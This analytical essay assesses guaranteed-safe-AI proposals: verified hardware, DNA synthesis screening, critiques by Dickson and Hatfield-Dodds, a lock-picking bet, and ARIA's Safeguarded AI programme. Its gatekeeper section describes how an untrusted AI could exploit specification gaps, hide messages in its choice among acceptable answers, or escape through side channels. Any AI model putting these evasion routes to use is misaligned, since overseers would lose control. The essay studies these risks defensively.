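Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX, a protected area inside the processor, as an existing step in this direction. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on SGX and related products. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from fully updated machines. Intel responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside the threat model. That is a fair defence of SGX as a product for cloud customers, but it doesn't help when a chip must enforce restrictions on its own owner, who has the time and physical access to take it apart.

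Location checks have a better physical basis. In late 2025 Nvidia demonstrated optional software that estimates where its AI chips are, partly from how long they take to exchange messages with the company's servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 km, so the chip is at most 600 km away. This is a proof from physics that needs no detailed model of the network, because delays can only make the chip look further away than it is. But the check locates whatever holds the chip's secret key. An owner who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer near the server and move the chip anywhere, so the check is reliable only if the chip's tamper protection prevents this.

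### How wrong can the model be?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for an unreliable world model, which gives a sense of how accurate models of hardware have to be. If the error rate is at most δ per step, the bound for n steps is (1 − δ)ⁿ. For small δ this is close to e^(−nδ), so nδ has to stay well below 1 to keep the bound near 1. With n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.37 for δ = 0.0001 and 0.99 for δ = 0.000001.

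A controller that acts ten times a second takes ten thousand steps in 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, δ would have to be about 3 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that by observation.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to ease the problem. One is to verify a system for only a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The other is to monitor it for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful because the guarantee is relative to a model, and the monitor checks that model. But the objection does show that the guarantee is weaker than the word suggests.

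The formula also needs a stable estimate of δ, and this is the requirement an adversary undermines most. Suppose a memory chip departs from its logical model on one access pattern in a trillion. If patterns came up at random, the chance of hitting a bad one in 10,000 steps would be about one in 100 million. An attacker who knows the bad pattern uses it on the first step, so for that attacker δ is 1. Rowhammer is an attack of this kind, in which a program deliberately causes memory errors that ordinary programs almost never cause.

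Omohundro makes the same point about mechanical engineering. Engineers have reliable models of how steel beams bend, but someone who tampers with the beams during manufacture can make them fail in ways the models don't cover. Omohundro argues that formal models must also cover the ways an attacker could break their assumptions. In practice, this means replacing an average error rate with a limit that holds for every action open to the attacker.

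Models of physical systems work very well when nobody is trying to make those systems fail. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Wind and traffic put a bridge under stress, but they aren't chosen to exploit flaws in its design.

### DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser receives a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and makes the corresponding molecule. One could require it to refuse certain sequences:

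if any entry on list L occurs in the order, the machine makes nothing

Checking this means comparing strings, so engineers can verify the software by ordinary methods. They would still have to show that the machine makes only what the software specifies, and that its owner cannot bypass the check.

The rule catches only exact matches, but DNA has several spellings for most of the building blocks of a protein. If each of 100 building blocks had three spellings, a protein could be written in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. A better rule translates the order into protein before comparing it with the list, which is still a symbolic operation. But two proteins with different building blocks can do the same job, and comparing strings can't determine which ones do. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that commercial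 screening software missed many of them. After the suppliers improved the software, it still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

The most extreme case is a rule to refuse whatever harms humans. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this in their worked example, where the synthesiser must reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that promote health. The world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

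More biological knowledge would not solve the whole problem. Hatfield-Dodds also challenged supporters of the approach to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics. The same sequence may be part of a weapon in one building and part of a vaccine project in another, so the rule would have to include who is asking and why. The limit of what can be specified lies somewhere between the translated list and the rule about harm, and it shifts as biologists learn to predict function from sequence.

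### Dickson's objections

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of proofs about the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, counts it among the two most substantive critiques. Dickson starts with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that certain internal faults would not make the code fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Such proofs do not address the remaining 80% or so.

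Dickson argues that the models don't exist for biology. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading group simulated a single cell, much simpler than a human one, for 20 minutes of its life.

A perfect simulation would also require the body's exact starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson complains that the guaranteed safe AI paper deals with this problem in a footnote. The footnote proposes inferring the starting conditions from data and allowing for uncertainty conservatively. This is sensible in principle, but nearly all the work remains to be done.

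Supporters have replied that Dickson attacks a broader claim than the one they make, since their list of first tasks asks only for synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. This is partly right, because checking against a list of pathogens does not require simulating a human body. But supporters have made the broader claim too. The same paper includes it as a worked example, and Tegmark and Omohundro go further, describing design software that would release only molecules "provably safe for humans".

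Dickson also says that supporters expect failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not rely on this, because a specification can include an acceptable probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the approach, but the probability of harm still has to come from a model.

Omohundro replies that a proof can put bounds on everything a system might do and show that nothing within those bounds is unsafe, without simulating the system. For example, if a drone's position is uncertain by 2 metres and the nearest wall is at least 5 metres from the estimated position, the drone is not touching the wall. The location check on AI chips works the same way.

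Enclosures can become too large to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated returns the interval from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). Cleverer methods keep track of the connection, but the number of connections grows very quickly in a large system. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the same critic calls the claim that useful enclosures of this kind are feasible "risible". That is too harsh for drones and signal delays, but it seems fair for the effects of an unfamiliar molecule on a human body, since nobody has proposed an enclosure that would exclude harm without excluding nearly everything.

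A conservative rule would allow the machine to make only sequences that experts have approved. Proving that the machine follows this rule requires no biology, but the experts need a great deal of it to decide which sequences to approve. The rule would also stop most research on anything new.

Dickson's remaining objection applies even to simple rules. Even if a synthesiser comes with a flawless proof, a buyer still has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring, no defects and no hidden additions. Checking that a chip matches its design takes a laboratory and may destroy the chip, while anyone can recheck a mathematical proof on a laptop. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe an attack in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip. The capacitor charges a little each time a rare instruction runs, and opens a backdoor when it is full. They propose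 protected factories, a secure record of where each part has been, and designs that are easy to inspect. Dickson expects that proofs about physical machines will need intensive, continuous inspection, and no one has given a good answer to this part of the critique.

### The lock bet

One project in *Provably Safe AI* was to simulate mechanical locks and the ways of picking them, and then design a lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

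Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless all of the following exist by then:

- a formally verified design for a mechanical lock
- a proof, as part of the verification, that nobody can pick it mechanically
- at least three consistent physical copies

If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If it is unclear whether the locks were made, or if no credible expert tries to pick them, each gives half the stake to charity. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the pickers may study it in advance. Goldhaber asked why a single prototype wouldn't be enough. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock that can be made only once has little practical use, and that a picker might bend a part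 during the contest.

Soon after the two began settling terms, others asked what "pick" means. One commenter asked about a custom device that damages nothing but does something no locksmith would expect, and suggested ruling out a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that feels the pins and adjusts its own shape. A third argued against defining the word before making the bet, because finding a sound definition is a large part of the task. The two left it to an arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong to judge whether the definition in the eventual proof is adequate.

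Mechanical locks have the same specification problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, published a list of six main ways to defeat a lock, one of which is picking. The others include decoding, attacks on the control of keys, and impressioning, which means making a working key from the marks that the lock leaves on a blank one. A proof that a lock can't be picked would not rule out the other five.

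Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that went to hobbyists in 2026. Its maker had designed it to carry the key inside, out of reach of picking tools, and had added a plastic pin to frustrate impressioning. A lock picker opened it after more than an hour of gently turning a brass blank in the lock and filing the blank wherever the pins left marks. Hackaday remarks that whether the lock is still "unpickable" depends on the definition. The lock had no formal proof, so this case has no bearing on who wins the bet.

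Omohundro would separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the right shape. This is a good design principle, and it can be stated precisely. Whatever someone can feel or measure at the keyhole must be the same for every wrong key. Proving this for a real metal lock would require limits on friction, wear, sound and manufacturing error.

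At odds of 10 to 1, Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. Goldhaber later put the chance below 10%, without conceding, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months and it was unclear how much AI alone could speed one up. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, nobody appears to have published a verified design, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win. But Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries, which seems to be what happened, so the result is better evidence about the demand for proofs about mechanical objects than about whether such proofs are possible.

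## Does success in narrow domains say anything about general-purpose AI?

The answer depends on what the success is meant to show. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI make three claims about how verified software and hardware could help with general-purpose AI, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified infrastructure limits the damage any AI can do | Capable AI attackers fail against verified systems, and few other routes to serious damage remain | Attackers do as much damage through the parts nobody verified |
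| Tools and habits carry over from narrow domains to broader ones | Specifications get cheaper and more accurate as teams move to less formal domains | Proofs get cheaper, but every new domain needs a new specification from scratch |
| A gatekeeper can make a general AI safe by accepting only outputs that come with proofs | A general AI does useful, open-ended work through a gatekeeper, and skilled attackers get nothing harmful past it | The specification lets harm through or blocks most useful work |

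Verified kernels and protocols are good evidence for the claim about infrastructure, weaker evidence that the tools carry over, and almost no evidence about gatekeepers for general AI.

### Limiting the damage

Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that each verified system leaves a hostile AI less to exploit, so a growing "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover harder. This argument doesn't require anyone to specify how an AI should behave. A proof that no message can make a server leak its keys holds whether the attacker is human or superhuman, provided the attacker can only send messages.

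In October 2025 a supporter of formal methods added in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* that the threat of a superintelligent AI that has escaped its developers might justify the cost of hardening a power grid very thoroughly, even though the threat of human attackers may not. The same post quotes a researcher in AI control, the field that tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be hostile, as saying "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Plans to contain an AI usually rely on ordinary software like this, so a bug in that software could make the plans fail.

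How much protection this gives depends on what remains unverified. Verifying nine of a power company's ten internet connections delays an attacker who can try all ten, but does not stop them. Adoption may also be slow. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons why many industries are slow to defend themselves, including that software updates for medical devices are regulated and that some systems cannot be taken offline for repair.

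Experts consider formal verification of security properties important, but not the top priority. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists. It came ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing information about incidents and controlling AI agents' permissions.

Some attacks don't break any rule that a computer could check. Wei Dai gives the example of someone who lives in an impregnable fortress. An AI uses a convincing but false argument to persuade them to give up their goals, while the fortress works exactly as specified. Dai asks whether the owner still has secure property rights, and how anyone could define "secure" without referring to the owner's goals.

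Dai also asked how such modest first projects could be an alternative to pausing AI development, since proving that a voting system runs correctly does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro replied that only the initial stage was modest, because more advanced safeguards need hardware and software that everyone can trust. Omohundro had signed an open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but thought that it would be short and that people would have to use the time to build provable safeguards. This is a good reason to do the work during a pause, but it doesn't show that the work can replace one, because nobody has built the later stages, which would address Dai's examples.

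### Carrying the tools over

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that many narrow applications can add up to something fairly general. Each would have its own world model and specification, but the method for producing them would be the same. Proof checkers and AI provers clearly carry over between domains, since they work on any statement written in their formal language.

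*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a related case about arguments in which a person checks the short, readable part and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This works well when the person's part really is short. For sorting a list, it consists of two conditions. For running a hospital, it would have to cover everything that patients, staff and the law require, and a better proof checker would not shorten it.

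Some habits carry over too, such as asking for a safe bound where an exact prediction is impossible. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests comparing every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. A model of a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres would show whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, nobody would need to simulate a whole body. Ammann admits that this check is too hard for now and would rule out some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so it wouldn't catch a toxin. The idea of a conservative bound comes from formal methods, but nearly all the work would be biology.

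Separate guarantees may also fail to combine. Suppose one team proves that a power grid stays stable as long as demand never rises by more than 5% in a minute. Another team proves that its scheduler charges every electric car by morning at the lowest price. When the price drops at midnight, the scheduler starts charging a million cars at once. Both proofs are valid, but the scheduler has broken the assumption behind the grid's proof. Engineers can prevent this by adding a limit to the scheduler's specification, if someone has noticed that the two systems interact. Noticing this gets harder as systems are added, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of systems.

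Research on AI agents gives an early indication of how well these methods transfer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents may do. As in the tests on software, translations into formal rules were usually grammatical but often had the wrong meaning. Only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, had reached production, and its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead.

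The survey also describes a "verifier tax". In a study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent rebooking a passenger might cancel the old ticket and then find that a rule blocks the new booking, leaving the passenger without a flight even though the agent took no forbidden action.

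Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann considers it unpromising for chatbots, one of the main uses of general-purpose AI, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

### The gatekeeper

One way to make a general AI safe would be to prove things about the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is hopeless, because even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Many supporters of formal methods agree. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls the approach a "nonstarter" and points to a 2024 attempt by Jason Gross and colleagues. Even for a toy problem, the computation their proofs required grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required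 nearly eight times as much computation.

Omohundro's argument avoids this problem. Nobody has to understand the AI if it can act only by submitting a program with a proof:

1. People write a safety specification and a world model.
2. The AI, which nobody trusts, writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker examines the proof.
4. The program runs only if the proof passes.

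Omohundro says that if the AI can't supply a proof, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A simple program can check a proof even though finding it may take enormous intelligence. One checker for the proof language Metamath is about 350 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon, and it can check some 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. Even a superintelligence can't prove a false statement if the checker and its axioms are sound.

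An AI can, however, prove a true statement that is less useful than people think. Ordinary programmers run into gaps in a specification by accident, but a hostile AI would search for them. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would get past a gatekeeper that required only ascending order. Leaving the specification to another AI would help only if that AI were trustworthy.

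A specification that accepts more than one answer also lets an AI hide a message in its choice. If N answers are acceptable, the choice can convey up to log₂ N bits. Suppose the AI sorts customer records by surname, and 30 surnames are each shared by two customers. Each pair can go in either order, so there are 2³⁰ acceptable lists, about a billion, and the AI can hide a 30-bit message in the one it picks. Adding a rule for ties closes this channel. Ammann's more general remedy is to require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

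Uniqueness is much harder to require of programs, because countless programs can sort a list correctly while differing in variable names, layout and running time. Ammann suggests limiting the amount of choice where uniqueness is impractical, but someone would have to decide how many bits of choice are safe. The October 2025 post accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI could probably escape through side channels, which are physical effects, such as timing, that the proof leaves out. Its author is betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. Ammann similarly limits the approach to AI that is too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physics by thought alone.

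Critics have also pointed out a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A gatekeeper for code has to distinguish a safe program from one with a security hole nobody has seen before. If its world model can't do this, it must reject nearly everything or let some holes through. One commenter argued more generally that an AI allowed to help in ways nobody has considered can probably also do harm in ways nobody has considered. This seems right for open-ended work, but the trade-off doesn't exist for a task with one correct answer.

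Nobody appears to have tested a gatekeeper that requires safety proofs for everything a general-purpose AI does. Verified code for Signal or a helicopter shows that the checking step works when people know which properties to require, but that step was already the part of the argument least in doubt.

### Competition and loops

Even a gatekeeper that works might go unused. One reply to Omohundro's proposal was that requiring proofs for all potentially dangerous applications would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis and favours verified software, makes a similar objection to replacing general AI with verified tools. He argues that explicit software won't match machine learning at what it does best, so some unverified AI will remain and its risks will still need attention.

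Max Tegmark proposes letting a neural network learn a task and then converting what it has learned into ordinary code. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a small network that learned to add binary numbers. Software converted the network's method into Python, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the method is correct for all numbers. In a later talk, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract in this way. Addition is a poor test of this because people already had a short algorithm for it and an exact definition of the right answer, whereas nobody has either for recognising a tumour in a scan.

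The cost of proof is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions built and verified a system in five weeks, from the application down to a finished chip design. The author argues that verification now saves money, because nobody could otherwise trust code that AI produces so fast. However, the author specializes in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same result. More importantly, inexpensive proofs help only where a specification exists. The objection about competition therefore still holds for conversation, image recognition and much of what people buy general AI for, but it is now much weaker for cryptography.

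Regulation could make competitiveness matter less. Tegmark wants to outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bars drugs whose makers can't say how often side effects occur. But a developer in a country without this law could still sell an unverified system. A gatekeeper also enforces whatever specification its owner chooses. One critic asked what would stop someone from using the same method to prove that a plane will fly into any building the plane's owner names.

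Hatfield-Dodds also argues that tools get turned into agents, because the only difference between them is "a trivial for-loop". Someone can ask a tool for a robot's best next action, have a program carry out the answer, and then ask again. Checking each step separately may not help. If a rule allows payments of up to £1,000, an agent can still send £100,000 in a hundred payments, so the specification has to cover the whole sequence.

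Some physical systems can be kept safe with what Ammann calls the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced AI controls the system, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. Before each step, a checker tests whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Since the system starts out recoverable and every permitted step leaves it recoverable, it stays recoverable however long the loop runs, as long as the world model is right. This method works for a drone, which can hover or land, but not for an agent that sends emails, because no backup controller can unsend them. It also works only when the checker is in use, and anyone with their own copy of the AI can run it without the checker.

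Much of this dispute is about how strongly supporters state their claims. Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. Goldhaber is more cautious, and speaks of guarantees for an AI system "in a specific narrow area", such as power infrastructure, in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, reports that Goldhaber and Ammann see the framework as one part of a defence in depth, in which each imperfect layer stops some of the failures that the others miss. Hatfield-Dodds also wants a portfolio of methods that includes verification. On this view, a gatekeeper doesn't have to stop every failure, but it can justify deploying an AI that would otherwise be unacceptable only if the other layers are good.

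### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical test of these ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, research on training AI to use those tools, and applications.

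In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple, then director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, and Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

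According to the May 2026 thesis under Ammann, the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to improve societal resilience (society's ability to withstand attacks and failures), starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page adds that the original plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. This undermines a gatekeeper, because people who can download a powerful model can run it without one.

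The change supports the narrow start in one respect, because verified software is useful even if governments never reach an agreement, whereas a universal gatekeeper needs nearly everyone to take part. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The firewall would need rules about which messages may pass, but not a general definition of harm.

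ARIA has also given up a large part of its original aim, since it no longer counts on gatekeepers becoming the normal way to deploy powerful AI. The critics who doubted that the world would accept the cost and restrictions look right so far. But ARIA didn't build a gatekeeper for general AI and find that it failed, so its decision is little evidence of whether one could work technically.

Dropping the call for physical applications also removed one of the best chances to find out how well the tools carry over. Some smaller projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December.

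The new plan also relies more on general-purpose AI than the old one did. Dalrymple and colleagues had considered an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover comparatively safe to train. ARIA now expects fleets of general AI agents to use its tools, and Dalrymple hopes that frontier companies will train their models on them, partly because a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests. The May 2026 thesis says that the agents need not be "blindly trusted", but lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. By Omohundro's argument, their steerability shouldn't matter, because the checker catches every bad proof. It matters to ARIA because AI will also help people write and review the specifications, and the checker doesn't test whether those are right.
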